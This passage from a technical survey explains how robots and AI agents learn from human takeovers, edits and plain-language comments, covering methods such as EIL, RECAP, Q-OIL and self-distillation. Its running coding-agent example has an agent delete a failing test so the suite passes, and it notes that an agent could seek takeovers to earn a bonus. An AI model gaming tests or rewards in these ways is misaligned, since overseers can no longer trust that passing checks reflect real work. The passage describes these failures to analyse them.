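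Spencer and colleagues use those steps as well. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), assumes that the expert leaves the model alone as long as its behaviour is good enough. It learns a score $Q(s,a)$ for each action, where higher means worse, and a threshold $B$ separates acceptable actions from bad ones. Each run with a takeover provides three kinds of training data:

| Part of the run | What EIL assumes | Loss |
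|---|---|---|
| Steps well before the takeover | The action was good enough | max(0, Q(s,a) − B) |
| Steps just before the takeover | The action was bad | max(0, B − Q(s,a)) |
| The expert's own steps | The action beats every alternative a′ | Sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)) |

Suppose a reviewer watching run A sees that the agent is about to edit the parser at step 3 and takes over to open the configuration file instead. EIL treats steps 1 and 2 as good enough and the edit as bad. Let the threshold be 0 and the current scores be −0.5 for step 1, 0.2 for step 2, −0.3 for the edit and 0.1 for opening the file. Step 1 has no loss because its score is already below the threshold. Step 2 has a loss of 0.2 and the edit a loss of 0.3. If the edit is the only alternative to opening the file, the takeover adds a loss of 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4. Training therefore makes step 2 more acceptable and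 the edit less so, and ranks opening the file above the edit.

The absence of a takeover counts only as mild approval. A step that the reviewer lets pass has to score below the takeover threshold, but it doesn't have to beat other actions, which suits tasks with several acceptable solutions. Like an unpressed stop button, the absence of a takeover is evidence of approval only if the reviewer was watching.

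Spencer and colleagues show that a policy trained only on the expert's own steps may recover well from trouble and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding it. Similarly, a driver who has only practised pulling out of skids hasn't learned to slow down before a bend.

In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) tested their method, EIL, on a model car a tenth of full size, which chose among 64 short manoeuvres. The car planned 15 steps ahead, so it had usually committed to a bad position well before it got there. The researchers therefore marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. The car learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, about a minute of driving. In simulation, EIL needed fewer expert samples than plain imitation, DAgger or Human-Gated DAgger, but the simulated expert was a program that took over exactly when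 its own score crossed a threshold, as EIL assumes. The learned score doesn't predict future reward, as the paper explains. It only separates good enough driving from bad, so it doesn't train the car to drive any better once the expert stops intervening.

### When people take over

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) replaces the fixed threshold with a model of how takeovers happen, based on what the person would have done and what they expect the robot to do. It learns a policy both from takeovers and from their absence. In experiments that included a physical robot and a study with people, a handful of takeovers was enough to learn a policy.

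Both methods depend on an assumption about when people step in. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, checked such assumptions with eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The researchers trained a separate network on each task to estimate how good each situation and action was. By that estimate, the robot's actions were about as good when people took over as when they didn't. Takeovers followed a lack of progress, when the estimated value of the robot's situation had levelled off or fallen over several steps.

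EIL's treatment of the steps just before a takeover is therefore risky. If a coding agent rereads the same files for six steps until the reviewer loses patience and takes over, no single step is to blame, and the first reading was probably sensible. Penalizing only a short window before the takeover misses most of the wasted steps, but extending the window penalizes good steps too.

By the same estimate, the corrections were also worse than the demonstrations people gave, and they often failed to improve the robot's position. After training, the robot's preferred action usually looked at least as good as the person's in the same situation. Teegavarapu and colleagues think this is mostly a difference in strategy. For instance, a person might grasp an object from the left when the robot has learned to grasp it from the right, so imitating the person would mix two incompatible methods. All these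 estimates came from a trained network, and its errors may account for some of the gap. The study also had eight participants, and the pattern may differ for people who know the robot well.

### A push as evidence about the reward

If someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the robot could copy that exact movement, or it could infer that the person wants it to stay away from laptops. The inference is more useful because it also applies to other movements. Bajcsy and colleagues (2017) proposed a method for learning from such pushes. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) restates that method and adds speech.

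The robot describes a run ξ by a list of features Φ(ξ), such as distance from obstacles and speed, and scores it as $\theta^{\top}\Phi(\xi)$, where θ holds the weight of each feature. If the robot planned the run $\xi_R$ and the push changes it to $\xi_H$, the model makes the push more likely the more it raises the score, and less likely the larger it is:

$$P(\xi_H\mid\xi_R,\theta)\approx\exp\big(\theta^{\top}(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R))-\lambda\|\xi_H-\xi_R\|^2\big).$$

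This is the choice formula of Jeon and colleagues with an added cost for effort. The robot then moves its weights in the direction in which the push changed the features. If ΔΦ is that change and Σ expresses how uncertain the robot is about its weights, then

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta_{\text{old}}+\Sigma\,\Delta\Phi.$$

A single correction can change several features at once, including some the person didn't mean to change. Suppose a driver steers a semi-autonomous car away from a traffic cone, which raises the feature for distance from cones by 1 and lowers the feature for lane-keeping by 0.5. With an uncertainty of 1 for both features, the weight on distance from cones rises by 1 and the weight on lane-keeping falls by 0.5. The car will now give less priority to staying in its lane, although the driver only meant to keep it away from the cone.

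QuickLAP uses what the driver says to separate the two. One language model reads the words, together with the feature changes, and marks the features they concern. Another estimates how much each weight should change, $\mu_i$, and how confident it is. The new weight is the old weight, plus a share of the push, plus a share of the change estimated from the words:

$$\hat\theta_i^{\text{new}}=\hat\theta_i^{\text{old}}+\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2+1}\,\Delta\Phi_i+\frac{1}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2+1}\,\mu_i.$$

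A clear statement makes $\sigma_i^2$ small, so the words determine most of the change in the weight. If the words don't concern a feature, $\Lambda_i$ is large and its weight barely changes. Suppose the driver asks the car to stay away from cones, and the language model outputs a suggested increase of 2 for the cone weight. With $\Lambda=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$ for cones, the weight rises by 0.09 from the push and 1.82 from the words. With $\Lambda=100$, $\sigma^2=10$ and $\mu=0$ for lane-keeping, that weight falls by only 0.005. If the driver had only told the car to be careful, $\sigma^2$ for cones might be 10 and the suggested change 0.5. The cone weight would then rise by 0.95, nearly all of it from the push.

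In a simulated task where a robot arm had to avoid a block, the error in the learned weights fell from 0.102 with pushes alone to 0.044 with QuickLAP. In a driving scene with a cone and a puddle, it fell from 0.594 to 0.076. A version that updated the weights from the words alone did about as well as QuickLAP on the arm task and in the hardest driving scene. The language models in that version were still given the changes in the features caused by the push, so this comparison doesn't show that pushes are unnecessary.

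The push mattered more with real users than in the simulations. Fifteen people without specialist training taught the simulated car with a steering wheel and their voice. QuickLAP learned more accurate weights than methods that used only pushes or only words, and participants ranked it above both. They also found it more understandable than learning from pushes alone, though not significantly easier to use. Abi Nader and colleagues attribute the push's larger role to the way people talk. Participants said things like "move to the right lane", which names no feature in the robot's list, and in these cases QuickLAP relied more on the push.

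The driving simulations used no more than six features, all chosen in advance. If the driver swerves because a passenger feels sick and no feature represents comfort, the car can only attribute the swerve to something else. Recording and transcribing a spoken correction and running the two language models also took roughly three to six seconds in these studies, which is a long delay when driving. Abi Nader and colleagues expect faster models to bring this below a second.

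### RECAP: takeovers beside practice

Imitating takeovers teaches a robot to recover from large mistakes, but not to become faster than the people who correct it. The robotics company Physical Intelligence combined takeovers with reinforcement learning in a method called RECAP (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$). The company used RECAP to train a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements.

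The robot attempts a task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an expert who can take over by remote control. People then label each run as a success or a failure. Each step earns a reward of −1, and a failed run ends with a large extra penalty. A second network, the value function $V$, learns from all the runs to predict the total reward from any given moment to the end of the run. For a run that will succeed, this total is minus the number of steps remaining.

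The advantage of an action compares two predictions 50 steps apart:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+49}r_k+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t).$$

Suppose the value function predicts that a shirt needs another 400 steps. If it predicts 330 after 50 more steps, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = +20, because the robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If it predicts 380 instead, the advantage is −30.

RECAP adds a line of text to the network's input that marks the advantage as positive or negative, then trains the network to imitate all the data, good and bad, with these labels attached. When the robot is running, the label is always positive. Researchers call this advantage conditioning. RECAP uses it instead of a policy gradient, the usual method in RLHF, because a policy gradient requires the probability of each action, which is hard to compute with the way this network generates movements.

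For example, suppose the robot picks up a shirt by the shoulder in 20% of the data and by the hem in 80%. If 60% of the shoulder grips have a positive label but only 20% of the hem grips do, shoulder grips make up 43% of the positive examples. When given a positive label, a network that has learned this pattern will therefore choose the shoulder about twice as often as in the full data. This shift can be exaggerated further when the robot acts, but Amin and colleagues warn that doing so too much can make its movements overly aggressive.

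An autonomous step gets a positive label if its advantage exceeds a threshold, usually set so that about 40% of the robot's own data qualifies. A step under human control always gets a positive label. If a reviewer took over run A at step 3, RECAP would label opening the configuration file as positive and use the value function to label steps 1 and 2. Unlike EIL, it doesn't automatically treat the agent's last steps before a takeover as mistakes. But the value function is also trained on runs that a person rescued. If people usually rescue the robot from a certain kind of trouble, the value function may underestimate how serious that trouble would be without them.

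### What RECAP achieved and what the takeovers added

The tasks were folding laundry, making espresso on a commercial machine and assembling cardboard boxes in a factory. Amin and colleagues measured throughput, the number of successes per hour, because it depends on both speed and reliability. The main baseline was the same model trained on demonstrations of each task, before it practised on the robot. Practice with RECAP more than doubled throughput for espresso and a varied set of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry. The company ran all the evaluations itself, but it also reports 13 hours of continuous espresso-making, which is hard to do with a fragile policy.

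Much of the doubling probably came from speed. If an espresso robot's failure rate falls from 20% to 10%, its success rate rises by only an eighth, from 80% to 90%, although it also wastes less time on failures. According to Amin and colleagues, takeovers do little for speed. Takeovers interrupt the robot's work, and even experts don't provide them consistently. They are mainly useful for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone.

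Two experiments used no takeovers. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots collected 300 autonomous runs in each of two rounds, and throughput rose by 50%. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, starting from a position in which it often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 autonomous runs, it succeeded 97% of the time. So people's judgements of success and failure were enough to remove a specific fault, provided the robot sometimes avoided the fault by chance.

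For box assembly, each round used 600 autonomous runs and 360 runs with takeovers. Throughput fell after the first round, then reached about twice its starting level after the second. Amin and colleagues say the takeovers helped, which is plausible because a robot that never manages a step by itself has no successful attempts to learn from. But they didn't repeat the experiment without takeovers, so the results don't show how much the takeovers contributed.

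Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same laundry data with a version of PPO and with a method that imitates actions in proportion to their advantage. Both ended with much lower throughput than advantage conditioning. PPO is designed for on-policy data, so having to learn from stored data put it at a disadvantage. The result favours advantage conditioning for robots that can't collect new data after every few updates, but is less relevant to software agents that can.

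### How far to trust the person's actions

RECAP labels every human action as positive, which is reasonable if experts always correct well, as Amin and colleagues acknowledge. The eight people in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues did not always correct well. HIL-SERL, which Luo and colleagues published in 2024, assumes much less about the quality of corrections. The robot practises while a person watches and can take over, and the person's actions are stored with the robot's own attempts. Reinforcement learning then estimates the value of the person's actions from the rewards that follow, so a clumsy correction that doesn't lead to reward needn't count as a good one. HIL-SERL also updates the policy during practice, whereas RECAP collects a batch of runs, retrains and repeats.

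Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method, Q-OIL, is a compromise. It gives a bonus reward for each step under human control, which encourages the robot to try what the person did, and also mildly pushes the robot to imitate them. The robot earns the task reward as well if the person's approach works, and if it doesn't, the bonus has less influence as takeovers become rarer.

A bonus for takeovers creates an obvious danger, because an agent can earn it by getting into trouble. Suppose a coding agent's blind edits always make the reviewer take over on the next step, which carries a bonus of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, ordinary reinforcement learning would raise the value of the blind edit by 0.99. Q-OIL therefore trains two estimates of value:

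$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),$$
$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+b+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $b$ is the bonus, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action. The bonus is zero unless a person is in control. The policy learns from $Q_{\text{opt}}$, but both estimates use $Q_{\text{task}}$ for the value of the future, and $Q_{\text{task}}$ contains no bonus. So opening the file during the takeover gains 1 from the bonus, and the blind edit before it gains nothing.

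| Method | The person's actions | The agent's steps just before a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| EIL | Better than every alternative | Bad |
| RECAP | Always positive | Judged by the value function |
| HIL-SERL | Judged by the rewards that follow | Judged by the rewards that follow |
| Q-OIL | Judged by the rewards that follow, plus a bonus | Judged by the rewards that follow |

Across simulated and physical robots, Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of competing methods. It also improved large pretrained robot models on two tasks that needed both arms. Q-OIL is therefore the better starting point when ordinary users provide the takeovers, though RECAP's simpler rule may work nearly as well with trained operators. Neither HIL-SERL nor Q-OIL can correct a person's mistake if the mistake also earns task reward. For example, if passing the test suite is the reward and an impatient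 reviewer takes over to delete a failing test, the deletion is rewarded.

### Edits and takeovers in software

People also correct agents that write. When someone asks an agent for an email, changes two sentences and sends it, they have supplied a better version without being asked for feedback. A team can treat the final text as a demonstration, or as a response preferred over the draft. The team can also infer a general preference from the changes, much as a robot infers a reward from a person's push.

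CIPHER, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024 as part of a framework called PRELUDE, infers preferences. A language model reads the draft and the edited version and describes in words what the user seems to want, such as short bullet points. For a later request, the system finds the most similar earlier cases and adds their descriptions to the prompt. The model's parameters don't change, and users can read and correct what the system has inferred about them. In tests on summaries and emails, CIPHER reduced the amount of editing more than the alternatives did. GPT-4 played the user in those tests, however, and it had fixed preferences to reveal. A person may change a sentence because of a fact that came up after the draft, and leave a bad paragraph alone because they are in a hurry. (Whether users keep or undo an agent's changes is also a product metric, with problems of its own.)

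For an agent that acts over many steps, an edit to the final result is less informative than a takeover. Suppose the user lets run A finish, restores the deleted test, undoes the parser edit and corrects the configuration file. The difference between the agent's files and the user's shows how the project should have ended up, but not that the agent should have opened the configuration file at step 3. Imitating the user's repairs would teach the agent to clean up after a blind edit, but not to avoid making one. Spencer and colleagues found this weakness in learning from recovery alone.

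A takeover at step 3 avoids this, and in one respect it is easier with software than with a robot. A coding agent can show a command and wait for approval, so the person doesn't have to react within a fraction of a second, and late or exaggerated corrections should be less common. DAgger's original procedure also becomes more practical, because an expert can pause a saved run at any step and write the command they would have used. But it can be hard to tell why a person took over. Someone who takes control of a web agent to type a password or approve a payment isn't criticising its last step, but EIL would mark that step as bad. An agent that learned from such takeovers might stop going to login pages. Asking people for a reason at each takeover, even from a short menu, would prevent the most obvious of these errors.

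The person's actions also have to be ones that the agent can take. Spencer and colleagues faced a small version of this problem because their car chose from 64 manoeuvres, so they replaced each stretch of the expert's steering with the most similar manoeuvre. A person who takes over a browser may drag a slider, use a keyboard shortcut or copy a number from another window. If the agent can only click and type, it may have no equivalent action to learn. If it never sees the other window, training it to type the number would teach it to guess.

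Like demonstrations, corrections have to come from someone who can do the task. DAgger guarantees performance only relative to the expert's, so the guarantee is weak if the expert is poor. RECAP and HIL-SERL can train an agent to outperform its teacher because reinforcement learning continues after the corrections stop, but they need a reliable judgement of success.

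## Learning from comments in plain language

People who can't do an agent's task, and so can't correct the agent, may still be able to say what went wrong. Before an algorithm can train on a comment such as "You should have read the configuration file first", someone has to turn it into rewards or probabilities. Researchers do this in three ways. They translate the comment into reward, train the policy with the comment as part of its input, or compare how the model acts with and without the comment.

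### Translating comments into reward

The crudest translation scores how positive a comment sounds and gives that score to the whole run, which throws away everything else in the sentence. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, kept the sentiment score but tied it to features of the task. Their learner assumes that the reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features, and it has to find the weights $w$. From each message it extracts a sentiment score ζ and a list $f$ of the features that the message is about, then fits

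$$\zeta\sim\mathcal N(f^{\top}w,\ \sigma^2).$$

This is linear regression, with a range of uncertainty around each weight that narrows as messages arrive.

Finding $f$ is the hard part because it depends on the kind of message, which Sumers and colleagues classify as evaluative, imperative or descriptive. Evaluative feedback, such as "Good job", is about whatever the agent just did, so $f$ contains the features of its last run. Imperative feedback, such as "You should have gone to the living room", is about an action the agent didn't take. Descriptive feedback, such as "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", names the features directly.

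In their experiment, one player steered a robot that collected coloured shapes, and a second player, who could see what each shape was worth, sent messages after each round. The learning program started with every weight at 0, give or take 5, and scored each message's sentiment from −30 to 30. The message "The light-blue squares are high valued" scored +13. The regression moves the weight for blue squares to about 12.7 and cuts its uncertainty from 5 to 0.7. The message "Keep it up excellent" scored +17. If the robot had just collected one each of four kinds of shape, all four weights rise to about 15.7, but the uncertainty of each falls only to 4.4, because the message doesn't specify which shapes it refers to.

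The researchers first recorded 104 pairs of people playing ten rounds each. Evaluative messages appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in 6%. Teachers tended to describe what they wanted at the start and to switch to praise and criticism as the learner improved. Another 148 people then each taught one of three programs. Averaged over the ten rounds, the basic program reached 34.7% of the best possible score, and a neural network trained on the earlier games reached 35.0%. A third version added the assumptions that someone who writes only "pink circles" probably likes them and that unmentioned features probably matter less. It reached 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores.

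This worked partly because the game had few features, all with obvious names, so a list of colour words and their synonyms was enough to find $f$. Nobody can write such a list for everything a coding agent might do.

*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) uses a language model to interpret comments. The model reads the comment alongside the agent's run and the positions of some landmarks, decides whether the person is judging a past action or suggesting a new one, and outputs situations labelled good or bad. A reward model learns from these labels, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual.

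The researchers tested the method with 26 people. An agent had to follow a hidden path through a grid scattered with furniture, and it received four comments per experiment. At first, none of the agents learned the exact path. People wrote comments like "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but the language model had no access to the path or the star. The researchers then added two paragraphs of instructions, in which they asked people to refer to step numbers or furniture, to say which parts of the run were good or bad, and not to compare it with earlier attempts. With these instructions, 25.5% of the agents learned the exact path, compared with 25.0% of agents that received the true reward for every square they visited. None of the agents trained on comparisons or on overall sentiment learned it.

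After a single comment, the agents did better than those given the true reward. A comment can recommend a square that the agent has never visited, whereas a reward only evaluates squares it has visited. By the fourth round, the agents given the true reward made fewer errors. Only 70.6% of the language model's labels were correct, compared with 63.7% of the labels derived from comparisons.

Another advantage of comments is that people change them as the agent improves. In a second test, an agent had to turn a Rubik's cube until an orange X appeared on the front. An agent trained on a programmed reward got stuck with three of the five squares in place, but ten comments were enough to produce the pattern. A person who sees the agent stuck can point to the corner that is still red.

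Labels on situations work less well for comments about order. If the label marks "the configuration file is open" as good, a coding agent earns reward for opening the file at any time, including after the blind edit, and may reopen it to earn more. This is the positive circuits problem that Knox and Stone found with praise. To capture "first", the reward model's input has to include what the agent has already done, and someone has to design the language model's prompt to account for that history. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues had to write a new prompt for each of their environments.

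### Asking for work that would earn praise

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train a model on comments directly instead of converting them to numerical rewards. The model answers a set of questions, and a reviewer comments on each answer. The model then trains to reproduce every answer, good or bad, with its comment placed before the question. When the model is in use, it is given a favourable comment before each question and produces the kind of answer that would receive that comment. RECAP trains robots in much the same way, but with "positive" or "negative" instead of a sentence.

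If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $x$ the question, $o$ the answer and $c$ the comment, the ideal result of this training is

$$\pi(o\mid x,c)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid x)\,P(c\mid x,o).$$

Suppose a coding agent repairs the configuration file in 20% of its runs and deletes the test in the other 80%. Reviewers write "fixes the cause" on 90% of the repairs and, through careless reading, on 10% of the deletions. If the agent is then asked for a run that would earn this comment, repairs get a weight of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and deletions get 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The agent now repairs the file in 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 69% of its runs, even though the test suite passes in every run.

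A second stage trains the model on new answers. The model is given a favourable comment and writes an answer to match it. The reviewer then comments on that answer, and the reviewer's comment replaces the favourable one in the training data. If the reviewer criticises the answer, the model learns to associate it with criticism.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. GRPO did about as well with numerical scores from the same reviewer, reaching 38.4%. The model had learned what the comments meant. After the first stage, it scored 68.5% on one benchmark when a favourable comment came first and 17.1% when the comment called the answer incoherent.

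The method still used numbers, although the paper's title describes learning without scalar rewards. The researchers kept only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and used numerical scores to pick out the favourable comments. The reviewer was also a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. When it imitated the vague comments of ordinary users instead of a professional reviewer's, accuracy fell by 2.5 points in a smaller version of the experiment. The loss is modest, but real users' comments may be vaguer than the model's imitations.

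Some comments also created a feedback loop. When the researchers asked for concise answers, the model wrote shorter ones, the reviewer praised them for being concise, and training made the next answers shorter still. The researchers had to remove comments about length. All these tests used single answers. In a run of 20 steps with one comment at the start, the model would have to work out which steps the comment was about.

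### Comparing the model with itself

After this kind of training, a model treats the comment as a prediction of how people will receive its work, so putting a complaint before the task leads it to produce bad work. An ordinary chatbot, by contrast, usually fixes the format if a user complains that it ignored the required one. *Self-distillation* uses this ability to act on complaints by training a model to behave without added context as it does with it.

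Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, apply it to the messages that users write after an answer. The model first answers as usual. When the user's next message arrives, the researchers add it to the original prompt, with a note that this is a future message to use as guidance. They don't ask for a new answer. They run the same model over the answer it has already given and record how likely each token would have been if the model had known about the message. With $x$ as the conversation so far, $o$ as the user's message and $y_i$ as token $i$ of the answer, the advantage of the token is

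$$A_i=\log\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})-\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}).$$

Tokens that the message makes less likely get a negative advantage, and training makes them rarer.

The formula follows from the aim of making the model without the message match the model with it. Let $p(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ without the message and $q(v)$ the probability with it, and keep $q$ fixed. A standard measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$. Its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

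$$\sum_v \nabla p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}+\sum_v\nabla p(v).$$

The second sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, the direction that reduces the divergence is

$$\sum_v p(v)\,\nabla\log p(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}.$$

This is a policy gradient with $\log q-\log p$ as the advantage, so matching the two distributions is the same as reinforcing tokens by their log-ratio.

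In this example, the agent is about to take step 3 of run A, and each possible action counts as a single token. The comment is "You should have read the configuration file first".

| Next action | Probability without the comment | Probability with it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the date parser | 0.40 | 0.05 | ln(0.05/0.40) = −2.08 |
| Open the configuration file | 0.10 | 0.60 | ln(0.60/0.10) = +1.79 |
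| Anything else | 0.50 | 0.35 | ln(0.35/0.50) = −0.36 |

GRPO would have rewarded the edit, since run A passed. Here the edit gets a strong penalty, and the comparison also shows what should replace it. A version of the method that needs less compute uses only the action the agent took. In this run, it would apply the −2.08 to the edit, and the freed probability would spread over all the alternatives. Kleine Buening and colleagues used this version and proved that it gives an unbiased estimate of the full gradient.

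The comment doesn't mention the deletion at step 11. If the comment doesn't change the probability of deleting the test, that step has an advantage of zero and training doesn't discourage it. The method also gives a token no credit for what happens later in the run. As in MONA, training reinforces a plan only if each step looks right on its own, but here the model itself judges the steps, with the comment in its context.

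The advantages seem to fall where a reader would expect. When a user asked for a more formal version of a draft email, words like "Hey" and "Just" received large negative advantages. When the user instead changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, the advantages were close to zero throughout, so the unrelated message did little harm.

### Training on real conversations

To test whether ordinary conversations contain enough of this information, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Most of their experiments used WildFeedback, the roughly 3% of WildChat in which users complained, asked for changes or otherwise reacted to an answer. Dropping conversations without a second message left about 14,000 conversations with 50,000 replies for training. They also trained one model on the same number of conversations picked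 at random from WildChat.

| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | IFEval (following instructions) | ArenaHard-v2 (hard maths and coding prompts) | ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| WildFeedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
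| WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Random WildChat | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

When trained on the selected conversations, the larger model improved on every test. The smaller one gained a lot on general requests but lost 1.2 points on hard prompts, about an eighth of its score there. When trained on unselected conversations, the larger model gained less, and its score on hard prompts fell slightly. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, gained between zero and two points. Changes of a point or less may well be noise, so the safest conclusion is that the replies help models follow instructions but do little for difficult maths or code.

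Training Qwen3-4B to imitate GPT-4's recorded answers halved its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement didn't come from copying GPT-4. But the advantage is meant for tokens the model itself generates. Because GPT-4 wrote these answers, the method's training on them was off-policy and its objective was only an approximation.

The personalisation tests used another language model, Qwen3-8B, in place of real users. It played someone who liked concise, casual summaries for beginners, and also judged the results. After 50 replies, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. When the simulated user's preferences were reversed after 250 replies, the model adapted to the new ones. In a longer test with Claude Haiku 4.5 as user and judge, a model learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

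These figures show how quickly the method can move a model towards a clear and constant preference. A model that plays a user from a written profile complains whenever the profile gives it a reason to, whereas a person may put up with a long answer or leave. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that their method can't distinguish an honest complaint from an attempt to get the model to abandon its safety rules.

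### A hint at the faulty step

In a chat, the user's message usually concerns the answer just above it, but a comment on an agent's run may concern one step out of hundreds. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, dealt with this problem while training its coding model Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, runs could reach hundreds of thousands of tokens.

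In one of Cursor's examples, an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist. It receives the error "Tool not found", then makes hundreds of valid calls and finishes the task, so the mistake hardly affects its reward. Cursor inserts a short hint just before the faulty message, such as a reminder listing the available tools. With the hint in its context, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher one. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those it gave with the hint, for that message only. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole run continues alongside this.

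In run A, the hint "Read the configuration file before changing any code" would go just before step 3, and "Do not delete tests" just before step 11. If the first hint stayed in view for the whole run, it could also lower the probability of reasonable actions at later steps, for instance by making the model more likely to go back and open the file. When each hint applies to only one message, the outcome reward alone trains the other steps. That reward also applies at step 11, where it still favours deleting the tests, so the second hint has to outweigh it.

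Cursor used hints for coding style and for how the model communicates, as well as for tool errors, but hasn't published results that separate their effect from everything else. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, puts Composer 2.5 third on an independent index of coding agents, with 63 points against 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5. Cursor had also trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, so the ranking shows only that the hints are compatible with a strong model. Nor does Cursor explain who or what writes them. (OpenClaw-RL, a system for training agents while people use them, extracts its hints from users' replies.)

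### Critiques that follow the agent's own steps

The writer of the added context can choose its form. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared two forms by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In one, the model learned from seeing a reference solution. In the other, it learned from seeing a critique of its own attempt. The critique repeated the attempt's correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step and continued from there in the same style. As a baseline, they trained the model with GRPO on whether its answers were right. Each model then tried 30 new problems, 12 times each.

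| Training signal | Attempts that were correct | Problems where the most common answer was correct | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong (GRPO) | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Critique of the model's own steps | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

The reference solution was correct but used a different method and notation from the attempt. When the model was given this solution, its predictions therefore differed from the attempt almost everywhere, and even attempts without errors got negative advantages throughout. With the critique, the negative advantages were concentrated around the error, and the correct steps before it got positive ones. These advantages resemble the output of a step reward model, but no one had to label the steps.

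The ranking of the three methods is more reliable than the exact gains. With 30 problems, the 3-point difference in the last column amounts to one problem. Kara and Ersoy also report the best score each method reached on those 30 problems at any point in training, which inflates all three scores. In both kinds of self-distillation, the model that saw the extra context was allowed to reason at length before answering, while the model being trained was not. Some of the 16-point gain over GRPO may therefore come from copying the habits of that longer reasoning, but this doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of self-distillation.

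A model with 32 billion parameters, rather than a person, wrote all the critiques. It was almost twenty times the size of the model in training and could look up the reference solution. The experiment therefore shows what an expert reviewer with endless patience could achieve.

Its findings about wording may still apply to comments written by people. If the critic only wrote "this step is correct" without repeating the step, the correct tokens got negative advantages. If it quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the wrong tokens got positive ones. Kara and Ersoy suspect this happens because language models tend to copy text from their context. A reviewer who pastes the agent's bad command into a complaint could therefore make that command more likely. Before training, a language model could rewrite people's comments to repeat the correct steps and leave out the wrong ones, although the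 experiment didn't include this.

### When comments speed up learning

A comment can shorten learning enormously, and theory gives some idea of when. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, consider an agent that has to find a hidden sequence of $L$ correct steps, with $|\mathcal S|$ options for each. They measure the difficulty by the longest series of attempts in which every attempt could still bring a surprise, meaning that two explanations of the task fit all the feedback so far but predict different rewards for the next attempt. They call this the transfer eluder dimension. It grows as follows, up to constant factors:

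| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty | With 12 steps and 5 options each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps were right | $\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^{L}$ | 244 million |
| Which step was the first mistake | $\lvert\mathcal S\rvert L$ | 60 |
| What the first mistake should have been instead | $L$ | 12 |
| The complete solution | 1 | 1 |

An agent that is told only whether it passed or failed has to search through whole sequences of steps. If it also knows where its first mistake was, it can solve one step at a time. With a correction, such as "You should have read the configuration file first", it needs only one attempt per step. Most of the saving comes from locating the mistake, which a person can do by marking the step without writing a comment.

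A real coding agent doesn't start from ignorance, so it would never need anywhere near 244 million attempts. The example also has no environment that changes as the agent acts. The more general result is that learning from comments is no harder than learning from reward, by this measure, provided the comments let the agent distinguish between any two explanations that imply different rewards. Comments on style alone don't meet this condition, because they don't show whether the dates are right.

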